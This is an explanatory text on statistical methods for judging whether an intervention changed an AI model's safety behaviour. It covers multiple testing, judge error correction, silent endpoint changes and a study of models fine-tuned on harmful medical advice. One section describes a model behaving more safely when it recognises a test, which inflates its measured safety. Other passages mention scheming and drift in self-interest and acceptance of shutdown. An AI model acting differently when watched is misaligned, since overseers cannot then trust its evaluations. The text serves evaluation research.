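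A developer whose readers care about false alarms has two options. One is to stop only when the Bayes factor against the hypothesis of exactly no change reaches 20, which limits false alarms to 5% if the prior was fixed in advance. This limit doesn't hold for every kind of null hypothesis or for some widely used default priors. The other option is to simulate how often the whole procedure would reach a wrong conclusion, as Patra and Jha recommend for any sequential Bayesian design.

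### Testing many behaviours

Suppose the developer checks 20 behaviours after an intervention, among them flattery, wrongful refusals and medical errors, and tests each at the 5% level. If nothing changed and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/20 = 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. *Holm's correction* gives the same protection and finds at least as many changes. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, the next with 0.05/18, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

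Relaxing the threshold still keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. If 15 of the 20 behaviours are unchanged, the developer can have flagged at most the five that did change before the first false alarm, so the threshold at that point is no higher than 0.05/15. The chance that any of the 15 unchanged behaviours gets a p-value that low is at most 5%.

*False discovery control*, which is less strict, limits the average share of false alarms among the reported changes. The usual method, from Benjamini and Hochberg, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × 0.05/20, then reports the k behaviours with the smallest p-values. The table shows the result of each method for five invented p-values. The other 15 are above 0.05.

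| p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 0.0025, passes | 0.0025, passes |
| 0.0026 | 0.00263, passes | 0.0050, passes |
| 0.006 | 0.00278, fails | 0.0075, passes |
| 0.009 | not tested | 0.0100, passes |
| 0.03 | not tested | 0.0125, fails |

One change would be significant under Bonferroni, two under Holm, four under Benjamini–Hochberg, and five with no correction. Holm suits a public claim that particular behaviours changed. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first screen to choose which behaviours to test again, when one false lead in twenty does little harm. It assumes the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction, though stricter versions work without that assumption.

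A correction for multiple testing must account for every test that was run, including unpublished ones. A developer who runs 20 tests, publishes three and corrects for only three has corrected far too little. The test of the main behaviour that an intervention targets can go uncorrected, but only if the developer named that behaviour beforehand.

### Why the largest effect shrinks

Correcting the p-values doesn't correct the estimates for the winner's curse. If 20 behaviours are all unchanged and each measured change has a standard error of 2.6 points, the largest apparent improvement will average about 4.9 points. If the behaviour that showed it is retested, its measured change will average zero (regression to the mean).

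When some effects are real, the largest one usually shrinks but doesn't disappear. The partial pooling formula estimates by how much. If true changes vary around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, the weight on an observed change is 2²/(2² + 2.6²), or 0.37. An observed rise of 7 points would then give an estimated true rise of about 2.6 points. A retest with new prompts doesn't require an assumption about how effects vary.

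Selection also makes intervals unreliable. Patra and Jha cite an analysis of 23,551 medical trials. Among those with p-values from 0.001 to 0.05, the 95% intervals missed the true effect about one time in ten, twice as often as they should.

### Searching for unexpected side effects

A list of 20 behaviours covers only the changes that someone thought to look for. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues use language models to propose the changes instead. Testing a hypothesis on the same data that suggested it would be circular, so they generate hypotheses from one set of prompts and test them on another.

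The method first groups prompts by topic and collects responses from the original and modified models. For each group, GPT-5 reads 20 responses from each model and describes how the two sets differ. Qwen3 then receives this description and the responses to the reserved prompts, one at a time. Without being told which model wrote each response, Qwen3 rates from 0 to 100 how well the response matches the description of the original model.

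If the description is accurate, responses from the original model should get higher ratings. The *AUC* is the probability that a random response from the original model gets a higher rating than a random one from the modified model, with ties counting half. Random ratings would give an AUC of about 0.5. A rank test provides the p-value, and the Benjamini–Hochberg method corrects for testing multiple descriptions.

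Detecting small differences takes many ratings, because with N ratings the standard error of the AUC is about 1/√(3N) when the models don't differ. If only one of the 135 descriptions passed, it would need an AUC of about 0.68 with 120 ratings or 0.60 with 400. The required AUC falls as more descriptions pass.

To check that the method can find a known change, Pope and colleagues instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to adopt one of 36 personas, such as a Buddhist or someone who wants power, and compared it with the same model without the instruction. They ran this test four times per persona and used only prompts about the other 35 topics. In every run, at least one validated description identified the persona, and on average 65% of the topics produced such a description.

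The rate varied from 88% for wanting to influence the world to 10% for opposing LGBTQ rights, a persona that the model seldom expressed. Another model judged whether each description matched the persona. On a sample of 60, it agreed with one human rater 77% of the time and with a second 83% of the time, while the two humans agreed with each other 77% of the time. Most personas are conspicuous changes, so the method would probably do worse on a subtle side effect.

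### What the search found in real interventions

Pope and colleagues then examined three modified models:

- a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model;
- a version of Llama 3 8B in which they had directly edited the weights to change ten facts;
- a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter.

The prompts came from three sets. Persona contains statements about values and personality, BOLD contains unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, and TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions. The table gives the average number of validated descriptions over three runs.

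| Intervention | Persona (135 tested) | BOLD (50 tested) | TruthfulQA (15 tested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The model trained on reasoning worked through prompts step by step and stayed on topic more. It also rejected harmful statements more consistently and favoured human oversight. Sometimes the style of its answers changed while its stated opinions hardly did. On statements about narcissism, for example, its probability of agreeing rose by less than 4 percentage points, but it replaced blunt answers with long analyses, and the AUC was 0.90.

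Editing ten facts had stranger effects. Average agreement with the Persona statements changed by only about 1.5 percentage points, so an ordinary benchmark would have shown little change. But the edited model described entertainers as political figures connected with Albania or the Soviet Union. One of the ten edits had made Tirana, Albania's capital, the answer to a question about where someone lived when he died. The model also answered personal questions in the style of a psychological assessment, and was more willing to justify harm or deception. That last difference was less distinct, with an AUC of only 0.595 for a description of the model endorsing ambitious goals at any cost.

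The model trained to forget Harry Potter more often left sentences unfinished or completed them with wrong or vague information, even when they were unrelated to the books. These differences were slight, with a highest AUC of 0.644, and the number validated depended on which model did the rating. Averaged over the three sets of prompts, Qwen3 validated 3.3 descriptions per set, GPT-5 nano 0.7 and a Gemini model 0.3. The effect on BOLD appeared in all three runs with Qwen3, so it probably isn't a fluke, but a developer using either of the other models might have missed it. According to all three models' ratings, training on reasoning caused the most change.

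A validated description helps to tell two models apart, but parts of it may be false. Most descriptions combine several differences, and a description can pass the test because just one of them is strong. A model produced the broader themes, such as the greater willingness to justify harm, by summarising the validated descriptions, and Pope and colleagues didn't test the themes separately. The whole search costs about nine cents per description in model fees, so it is a cheap way to find out what to measure next. To learn how much more often the edited model justifies deception, a developer would still need to write prompts about deception and run a paired test on new responses.

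## Ruling out other causes of a measured change

A statistical test can show that the labels before and after an intervention differ by more than chance would explain, but not that the intervention caused the difference. The judge may have made different mistakes on the two sets of responses, the provider may have changed the model in some other way between the runs, or the model may have become better at recognising tests. Collecting more prompts doesn't help with any of these problems, because the distortion they cause doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

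### How a judge's errors distort the change

A judge's *sensitivity* is the probability that it labels a truly unsafe response unsafe. Its *specificity* is the probability that it labels a truly safe response safe. The responses it labels unsafe are a mixture of unsafe ones that it caught and safe ones that it wrongly flagged, so

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

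Suppose the true unsafe rate fell from 15% to 9%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The developer would observe

before: 0.90 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85 = 17.8%

after: 0.90 × 0.09 + 0.05 × 0.91 = 12.7%.

The observed fall is 5.1 points instead of 6. Subtracting one line from the other gives a general rule for a judge whose error rates stay the same:

observed change = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true change.

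The factor in brackets, known as *Youden's J*, is 0.85. If the judge's error rates stay constant and J is positive, judge errors make a change look smaller, but on average they can't create a change or reverse its direction. The relative reduction shrinks more than the absolute one, from 40% to 29%, because false alarms raise both the before and after rates.

The error can be much larger if the intervention changes the style of the answers. Suppose the new version explains the dangers of a request before declining it, and the judge mistakes some of these explanations for harmful content. If specificity drops to 0.92 after the intervention, the second observed rate becomes 15.4%, and the observed fall shrinks to 2.4 points. Conversely, if specificity rose from 0.95 to 0.98 while the true rate stayed at 15%, the observed rate would still fall by about 2.6 points, making the intervention look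 effective.

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) measured how much style affects four open safety judges. A language model rewrote 100 responses, half of them unsafe, in the tone of a story. Human labels for the rewritten responses all matched the original labels, but the judges' error rates changed. The table applies those error rates to a model with a true unsafe rate of 15%.

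| Judge | Observed rate, original style | Observed rate, story style | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.9% | 21.5% | −10.4 points |
| ShieldGemma | 16.0% | 7.9% | −8.1 points |
| WildGuard | 24.9% | 18.3% | −6.6 points |
| LLaMA Guard | 24.6% | 30.0% | +5.4 points |

Three judges would report a large improvement and the fourth a deterioration, even though the content had not changed. These figures are rough because each error rate comes from only 50 responses. Few interventions turn answers into stories, and newer judges may do better. Still, a judge's published accuracy may not apply to a modified model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges validated on one model's outputs become less accurate on other models and defences.

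### Using the same judge for both runs

Changing the judge's instructions between the two runs can produce an even larger false change. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one judge model 12 versions of its instructions. The measured harmful-response rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Across the tested models, most of the variation came from differences in wording between instructions with the same structure and framing.

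The developer should save the judge's exact version, instructions and settings. It is safer still to keep the old responses and relabel them together with the new ones, in random order and without telling the judge which version of the model wrote each response. An update to the judge would then affect both sets equally.

Larsen found that even a judge with fixed instructions can give different labels to identical inputs. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) measured how often judges changed their verdicts when the safety policy was reworded without changing its meaning. It also ran the judges repeatedly on the same input at temperature 0 and subtracted the rate at which these repeated runs disagreed. Rewording still affected all four judges tested after this subtraction, but without it GPT-5.4-mini would have looked like the judge most sensitive to rewording.

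Mixing the two versions' responses together doesn't remove judging errors that depend on style. The judge might still grade the new version's responses more leniently, even without being told which they are.

### Correcting with human labels

To correct such errors, people label a random sample of responses from each version, and the developer compares their labels with the judge's. This gives a sensitivity and a specificity for each version. Rearranging the formula for the observed rate then gives

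estimated true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This correction is standard for imperfect medical tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for language-model judges. In the example where specificity dropped to 0.92, it turns the observed 15.4% back into 9%. If the developer had measured specificity only before the intervention and used that value, 0.95, for both versions, the second estimate would be 12.2%, and the estimated fall would be 2.8 points instead of 6.

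The corrected rate is less certain than the raw one. Let r be the observed rate among n responses that only the judge labelled, and t the corrected rate. Let s₁ be the sensitivity, measured on m₁ unsafe responses, and s₀ the specificity, measured on m₀ safe ones. Lee and colleagues give the variance as

[ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − t)² × s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + t² × s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁ ] / (s₁ + s₀ − 1)².

The first term is the sampling noise in the observed rate. The other two come from measuring the judge's errors on a limited number of human labels. Dividing by J² magnifies all three, so a J of 0.4 makes the standard error 2.5 times as large as it would be without the division.

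If most responses are safe, the specificity term usually dominates. Lee and colleagues propose a small pilot to decide how many safe and unsafe responses people should label. For the version before the intervention, the best mix is about four safe responses to each unsafe one. A simple random sample would contain nearly six safe responses to each unsafe one and give almost the same precision.

Suppose the judge labels 2,000 responses from each version, and both people and the judge label another 200 from each. With the error rates from the example and no pairing, the typical results would be:

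| Method | Estimated fall | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels without correction | 2.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 6.0 points | 3.4 points |
| The 200 human labels per version alone | 6.0 points | 3.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 6.0 points | 2.3 points |

The uncorrected estimate looks the most precise, but its 95% interval, from 0.1 to 4.7 points, does not contain the true fall. Correcting for the judge's sensitivity and specificity removes the bias but is slightly less precise than using only the human labels.

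*Prediction-powered inference* makes better use of the judge. It starts from the share of responses that people found unsafe, then adjusts for luck in which responses they happened to label:

estimate = human share + λ × (judge's share in the large sample − judge's share in the human-labelled sample).

For example, suppose people label 17% of their sample unsafe. The judge flags 20% of that sample but only 17.8% of the large one, so the human-labelled sample probably contained a higher share of unsafe responses than usual. The multiplier λ sets how much of the judge's 2.2-point difference to subtract from the human figure. Its best value before the intervention is about 0.7, which gives an estimate of 15.5%.

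Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance in large samples than correcting for the judge's sensitivity and specificity. If the judge is poor, the best weight on its labels (λ) is close to zero, and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. Both methods treat the human labels as the truth, so they can't correct errors in them.

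### Why each version needs its own human labels

Using the same hand-labelled sample to correct the scores of both versions would halve the labelling work, but it can give a badly wrong estimate of the difference between them. In one test in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), two models answered biology questions with known correct answers, and Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. After correction with a shared sample, Gemma was estimated to be 33 points less accurate than Qwen, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points less accurate.

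The cause was a judge that performed much worse on Gemma (J = 0.09, hardly better than guessing) than on Qwen (J = 0.38). No method gave a reliable answer with this judge. With a separate sample for each model, the correction gave a difference near zero and an interval from −64 to +53 points. Prediction-powered inference gave the right direction but put Gemma's lead at about 15 points, and its interval excluded the true value.

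Two versions of one model may differ less than Gemma and Qwen do, but the developer can't assume so. Fiedler recommends reporting the sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with a confidence interval for the difference in J. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that the models can safely share a correction. On mathematics questions, the interval included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 9 points behind Qwen when the two were almost equally accurate.

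### Silent changes to the served model

Many evaluators reach a model through an *endpoint*, an address that accepts prompts and returns responses. The provider can change what runs behind it without telling anyone. Grok ran on X with an altered system prompt three times in 2025. Its maker, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the third.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers for such changes. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" and requested one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Because these values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, the researchers compared the averages of neighbouring 24-hour windows and flagged a change only when the difference was both large and at least 12 standard deviations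 above its recent average.

Researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of monitoring. If changes came at that rate everywhere, there would be about a 19% chance of a change between two evaluations three months apart. But the rate varied a good deal between providers. Fireworks' 14 endpoints had nine suspected changes, while OpenAI's 19 had none.

None of the providers that Chauvin and colleagues contacted confirmed the changes. Two didn't reply, and two declined to give details, although one of these said it makes changes regularly. The method also can't distinguish a new model from a new chip or new software. In one case, the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, probably because the provider had made only a superficial change to how it converted tokens to text.

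### Tests of the whole output distribution

The monitoring above examines only the first token of a response. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) addresses the more general problem of testing whether two endpoints produce the same distribution of complete responses. The test needs only the responses.

It first measures how similar pairs of responses to the same prompt are, for instance by counting the positions at which both have the same token. It then calculates

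distance = average similarity within the old sample + average similarity within the new sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples.

If nothing changed, a new response resembles an old one on average as much as two old ones resemble each other, so the distance between the two samples is close to zero. A permutation test then gives a p-value by shuffling the responses between the samples.

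Suppose the old version answers a harmful prompt with "I cannot help" and "I cannot assist", and the new version with "Sorry, I can't" and "Sorry, I won't". Counting each word as a token, the two responses from each version match in two positions, while responses from different versions never match. The distance is 2 + 2 − 0 = 4, a clear difference, even though all four responses are refusals and the unsafe rate hasn't changed.

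Gao and colleagues found that a statistical test can detect fine-tuning even on unrelated prompts. They trained Llama 3 8B on computer code, then asked it to continue passages from Wikipedia. After 42 training steps, the test detected the change more than half the time. With ten responses per prompt, it also had a median power of 77.4% against versions that used less precise numbers or carried a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies a model's text. When they applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

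The measure of similarity determines which changes the test can detect. If it uses only the judge's label, safe or unsafe, the distance becomes the average of (qᵢ − pᵢ)² across prompts. This version concerns safety and can detect opposite changes that cancel in the average rate. But squaring removes the sign, so the developer still has to compare the rates to see whether the model became safer. The behavioural-shift audits of Richter and colleagues also depend on which property of the responses they score.

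The log-probability method is more sensitive but gives even less information about safety. On a set of deliberately altered small models, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning, which is unlikely to noticeably change the unsafe rate. The method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, but only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, return the probabilities it needs.

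In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement by looking for prompts where the two most probable first tokens are almost tied. They send random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that get more than one answer. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that it returns the same token nearly every time. They tried the method on 131 endpoints. Unnoticed changes can also affect a company's own model. The paper cites faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that degraded Claude's responses for weeks in 2025 before anyone detected them, and at the peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

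A developer can run such a check on the old version at the time of each evaluation. If the check finds a difference, the two evaluations aren't comparable, and the developer needs to evaluate the old version again. If it finds none, a large change to the served model is unlikely, though the check may have missed a change that affects only certain prompts.

### Designs that separate the intervention from other causes

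Better still, the developer can plan the evaluation so that other causes would leave different traces in the data.

| Design | What it rules out | What could still explain the change |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions at the same time, in random order | Changes in the server, tools or judge between runs | Judge errors that depend on style |
| A sham intervention | Effects of adding any text or doing any training | A difference between real and sham other than the intended one |
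| Behaviours that should not move | Causes that affect all behaviours alike | A cause that affects only the target behaviour |
| Switching the intervention off and on | A one-off event near the launch | Events that happen to follow the same schedule |
| An interrupted time series | A steady trend that began earlier | An event on the day of the launch |

**Running both versions at the same time** is usually the best choice if the old version is still available. For each prompt, the developer chooses at random which version answers first. Changes in server load, the judge or the websites an agent visits will then affect both versions about equally.

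A fresh run of the old version also gives a *null test*, a comparison of two samples from the same unchanged configuration. Suppose the old version gave 30 unsafe responses out of 200 in March. In April, the developer runs both versions together and finds 26 unsafe responses from the old and 18 from the new, out of 200 each. The fair estimate of the improvement is 4 percentage points, the difference between the two April runs. Comparing the new version with the March run would give 6 points, but 2 of those are the difference between the old version's two runs, which the intervention can't have caused. A 2-point difference could easily be sampling noise, but a much larger one would suggest that something else had changed.

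**A sham intervention** copies the procedure without the part that should make the model safer. For a safety system prompt, the sham could be a neutral text of the same length. For safety training, it could be the same number of training steps on harmless data in the same format. Kaplan uses this principle to isolate a harmful change, comparing a model trained on harmful medical advice with one trained only on sound advice.

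If the unsafe rate is 15% originally, 12% with the sham intervention and 9% with the real one, the safety content accounts for only 3 points of the 6-percentage-point drop. A direct paired test between the real and sham versions is enough to test this effect, because the original rate cancels out of the comparison. If the intervention involves training, the developer should ideally train each version several times, because a difference between single runs could be due to chance.

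Psychologists use similar controls in experiments on individual people. Daza (2026), in *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs*, describes a study of eight adults with severe intellectual disabilities in which a device played a short clip each time they responded. In a control phase, it played clips whether they responded or not. The researchers could then tell whether people responded more because of the clips or because responding triggered the clips.

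**Behaviours that the intervention shouldn't affect** can reveal causes that affect the whole evaluation. For example, a filter that blocks instructions for making weapons shouldn't change how often the model gives bad financial advice. If the unsafe rate falls by 6 points for weapons and by 4 for financial advice, a more lenient judge might explain both falls. Assuming the judge affected both rates equally, the developer can subtract 4 from 6 and attribute the remaining 2 points to the filter. But if each fall has a standard error of 2.6 points and the two are independent, the standard error of the difference is 3.7 points, so there is little evidence that the filter had an effect.

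This design suits filters better than training, because training can affect behaviours that seem unrelated, as the effect of code training on Wikipedia passages shows. A change in the second behaviour could then be a real effect of the intervention. If the second behaviour doesn't change significantly, the developer still needs an equivalence test to show that it stayed the same.

**Switching the intervention off again** makes coincidence less plausible. In an ABAB design, the developer measures the unsafe rate without the intervention, with it, without it and with it again. Unrelated events would have to coincide with every switch to produce the same pattern. In medicine, a treatment's effect can linger after the treatment stops, so researchers often insert a *washout* period before the next treatment, and a patient may have learned something that can't be unlearned. A language model is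 easier to reset because the developer can restore the old weights and system prompt exactly, though memories saved from earlier conversations could still carry an effect over.

A developer can test the intervention's effect by choosing at random which four of eight weeks to turn it on. There are 70 possible schedules, so if the four lowest unsafe rates all fall in the "on" weeks, the one-sided p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. The test is valid even if the rate drifts or neighbouring weeks resemble each other, because it relies only on the random choice of schedule. A four-week test is too short, because two weeks on and two off allow only six schedules, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17.

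### Time series and correlation over time

Sometimes the old version is gone and the developer has only a record of daily unsafe rates. An *interrupted time series* analysis uses the days before the intervention to estimate what would have happened without it. A basic model is

rate on day t = starting level + trend × t + effect × (1 after the launch, 0 before it) + noise.

If the unsafe rate was already falling by 0.1 points a day, its average over the 30 days after the launch would be 3 points lower than its average over the 30 days before, even if the intervention did nothing. In the model above, the trend term would account for this fall. But the model can't separate the effect of the intervention from that of anything else that happened on the same day, such as another update in the same release.

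Neighbouring days also tend to resemble each other. Statisticians call this *autocorrelation*. A news story may bring in more dangerous requests for a week, or a server fault may last for several days, so 30 days of data contain less information than 30 independent measurements. For a long series in which each day depends on the previous one with correlation ρ, the variance of an average is about

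(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

times what the usual formula gives. A test that ignores this raises false alarms much more often than intended:

| Correlation between neighbouring days | Variance multiplied by | False alarms in a test meant to allow 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 26% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 51% |

Judging a plot of the data by eye does not solve the problem. *Testing for Efficacy in Single-Subject Trials with Intervention Analysis*, by Savenkov, Wu and Neal, cites research in which this produced false alarms up to 84% of the time. Statistical models of the correlation need plenty of data. The paper reports that a standard version underestimates the correlation with fewer than 50 observations in each period, and that a corrected version still fails with fewer than 20 if the correlation is above 0.6.

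Savenkov and colleagues adapt for short series an older model by the statisticians Box and Tiao, which lets an effect build up over time. Each day's effect is a fixed amount ω plus a fraction δ of the previous day's effect, so it eventually levels off at ω/(1 − δ). With ω = −2 points and δ = 0.6, the total fall would be 2 points on the first day, 3.2 by the second and eventually 5. This model could suit an intervention that reaches users gradually as they update an app.

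The choice of statistical model can change the conclusion. Daza describes an experiment in which a participant slept too little in some periods but not in others, to test whether sleep loss raised blood sugar. The planned analysis gave p = 0.023. After the researchers revised the model to include other predictors, p was 0.66. As with the choice of test, the developer should choose the statistical model in advance.

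Autocorrelation matters less when the evaluation uses a fixed list of prompts. If the model and the judge stay the same, each day's responses are new independent draws, so correlation between days is a sign that something in the evaluation is drifting.

### When the model recognises the test

A model might behave more safely when a prompt looks like a test. An intervention that makes it better at recognising tests could then improve its score without making it safer for users.

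Suppose a model gives an unsafe response to 18.75% of harmful prompts when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested, and to none when it does. Before the intervention, it recognises 20% of the test prompts as tests, so its measured rate of unsafe responses is 0.80 × 18.75% = 15%. Afterwards, it recognises 52%, and the measured rate falls to 0.48 × 18.75% = 9%. This is the same fall as in the developer's example, but real users who make similar requests would still get an unsafe response 18.75% of the time.

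Running both versions together or switching the intervention off and on wouldn't reveal the problem, because the intervention did cause the fall in the test score. The fall would disappear whenever the intervention was switched off and return whenever it was switched on. A sham intervention would help only if it increased recognition by the same amount. The same question arises for the version of o4-mini that was trained against scheming.

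One check is to state in half the prompts that the conversation is a test. If this lowers the unsafe rate, the model behaves differently when told it is being tested. The check doesn't show how often the model recognises a test without being told, so the developer should also compare the improvement across prompts that vary in realism. If the improvement is large on obviously artificial prompts and disappears on realistic ones, recognition is a likely explanation. A similar improvement on both would count against that explanation, provided the realistic prompts pass as real.

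A model's written reasoning may mention that a prompt looks like a test, but the model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Comparing only the responses that don't mention a test can also be unfair. If the new version recognises the most blatant attacks as tests and its reasoning mentions this, removing those responses leaves it with a different mix of prompts from the old version.

### What evidence from real traffic adds

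A model is less likely to treat prompts from real users as a test, and those prompts reflect the actual mix of requests. The most direct study would randomly assign users to the old or new version and compare the rates of unsafe responses over the same weeks. Random assignment matters here too, because users' requests change from week to week.

The developer should assign each user, rather than each response, to the old or new version, and count the users who receive an unsafe answer. Suppose 100 users of the old version each make one harmful request, and 15 get an unsafe answer. With the new version, 100 similar users reword their requests after each refusal, sending 250 in total, and 15 users get one unsafe answer each. The unsafe rate per response falls from 15% to 6%, but the number of users who get an unsafe answer stays the same.

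Judge errors are a bigger problem in real traffic because unsafe responses are rarer. With a true unsafe rate of 0.1%, the judge from the earlier example would flag about 5,085 of 100,000 responses, of which only 90 would be unsafe. Halving the true rate would lower the observed rate by about 0.04 percentage points, while a rise in the judge's specificity from 95.0% to 95.1% would lower it by more than twice as much.

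People can remove the false alarms by checking every flagged response. The confirmed rate is then the true rate multiplied by the judge's sensitivity, so it can still be misleading if the judge misses a larger share of unsafe responses from one version than from the other. To check for this, people also have to label some of the responses that the judge passed as safe. They need to label many, because in this example only about 10 of the 94,915 responses it passed would be unsafe.

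A developer may not want to leave half the users on a version believed to be less safe. Regenerating responses to real conversations, as Williams and colleagues do, avoids this. Both versions can answer the same de-identified conversations without any user receiving the answers, and the comparison stays paired. But a regenerated response shows only what the model would have written next, not how the user would have replied or whether a second attempt would have succeeded.

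## What three published studies show

Readers can judge how much a published before-and-after comparison proves only if they know what it compared, how many prompts and responses it used, whether it paired them, how uncertain its results are and how it checked the judge. Kaplan's study of two small open models provides nearly all of this information. Two studies of OpenAI's commercial models found much larger effects, but their public announcements include much less detail about the measurements.

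### Two models made worse on purpose

Kaplan made models worse by known amounts to find out how small a change an evaluation could detect. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B, which can't. Kaplan fine-tuned both on answers to the same 6,000 medical questions and varied only the share of subtly harmful answers, from none to all.

The main test measured how often a model declined chances to gain resources, access or autonomy that its task didn't require. Each version of a model answered 30 questions in six wordings, twice per wording, for a total of 360 responses. Kaplan paired the responses by wording and resampled whole questions to get the intervals, so paraphrases of the same question didn't count as independent evidence. *Drift* is the change in the rate of declining, in percentage points, relative to a version trained only on sound advice. Two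 other tests covered whether the model accepted being stopped or modified and whether it refused harmful requests.

Another language model judged the responses. To check its labels, two reviewers labelled responses from a sample of 60 without seeing the judge's labels. Where a response took a clear position, the judge agreed with the reviewers 96% of the time. But one reviewer was an AI assistant, and the only human, Kaplan, labelled 20 of the 60. Even if the judge had agreed with Kaplan on all 20, that would be compatible with an error rate of 14%.

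### Null tests and sources of noise

Each version answered every question twice, so Kaplan could run a null test on each of 40 versions by comparing its two sets of responses. On the self-interest questions, the two sets typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for 2 of the 40 versions. On the other two tests, it excluded zero for 1 version and for none. That is 3 false alarms in 120 comparisons, when about 6 would be normal, so the intervals don't seem too narrow.

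Kaplan also split the noise in six comparisons into its sources. The models' randomness accounted for 73–96% of it and the judge for 2–16%, so more questions would improve precision far more than a better judge would. The judge's share covers only its inconsistency, which Kaplan measured by scoring the same responses twice. A mistake the judge makes both times isn't counted but can still bias the result.

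One such mistake turned up, in which the judge assigned a category to responses that misunderstood the question and took no position. Excluding these responses removed 10–17% of the pairs for Qwen with reasoning off, but changed the largest results by only about 3 points.

The minimum detectable change depended on how often a model already gave the safe answer. Qwen with reasoning on gave it about 95% of the time, and the test could detect a change of about 3 points. With reasoning off, Qwen gave it about 85% of the time, and the minimum was 6.5 to 8 points. Llama gave it about 63% of the time, and the minimum was 8 to 11 points. The test of harmful requests had only 35 questions and could not detect changes smaller than 11 to 23 points, so a non-significant result on that test is weak evidence that behaviour stayed the same.

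### The same weights with reasoning on and off

The table shows the drift in self-interest at five levels of harmful training data.

| Harmful share of the training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

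At 75%, the drift with reasoning on was −1.2 points, with a 95% interval from −3.2 to +1.4. The 90% interval lies within 2.9 points of zero, and a second training run gave a bound of 4.3 points. Both bounds are inside the 5-point margin that Kaplan used as a reference, but the paper states that this margin was not fixed before the measurements. The comparisons also used different servers, and the unmodified model's score varied by up to about 3 points between them. In the worst case, that variation would raise the first bound to about 6 points.

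Even so, this is better evidence of no change than most developers publish. But with reasoning switched off, the same weights had a drift of −30.4 points (interval −39.7 to −21.2). Asking more questions with reasoning on would only have narrowed the interval around a small drift.

A claim of no change therefore applies only to the configuration that the developer tested. A customer might switch reasoning off to save money, and the equivalence result would not apply to that configuration. Similarly, if reasoning already keeps nearly all responses safe, a test with reasoning on may find no improvement from a safety intervention that helps a good deal when reasoning is off.

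Part of the gap arises because scores with reasoning on are near the top of the scale, which leaves less room for differences. Log-odds roughly adjust for this. With reasoning off, the rate fell from 87.8% to about 57%, a change of −1.7 in log-odds. The same change would have lowered the rate with reasoning on from 96.6% to about 84%. Kaplan's test could easily have detected a 12-point fall, so reasoning must have done more than push scores towards the top of the scale.

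A small amount of reasoning is enough to hide much of the drift. In a separate experiment, Kaplan limited how long the model could reason before answering. The drift at 75% was −20.9 points with no reasoning and −4.7 after 256 tokens of reasoning, although most of the 256-token runs stopped before the reasoning was finished. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots also seemed to hide some of the drift, but that result is less certain.

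Unfinished responses also affected the main result. The fine-tuned versions used up their 8,000 tokens without answering on 30% of the questions for the version trained on sound advice and 40% for the one trained only on harmful advice. Kaplan discarded these attempts and asked again. When Kaplan instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, a drift of −4.4 points appeared at 75%, with an interval that excluded zero. The longest deliberations may have been the most likely to end badly, in which case dropping them made the model look better.

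### What harmless fine-tuning changed

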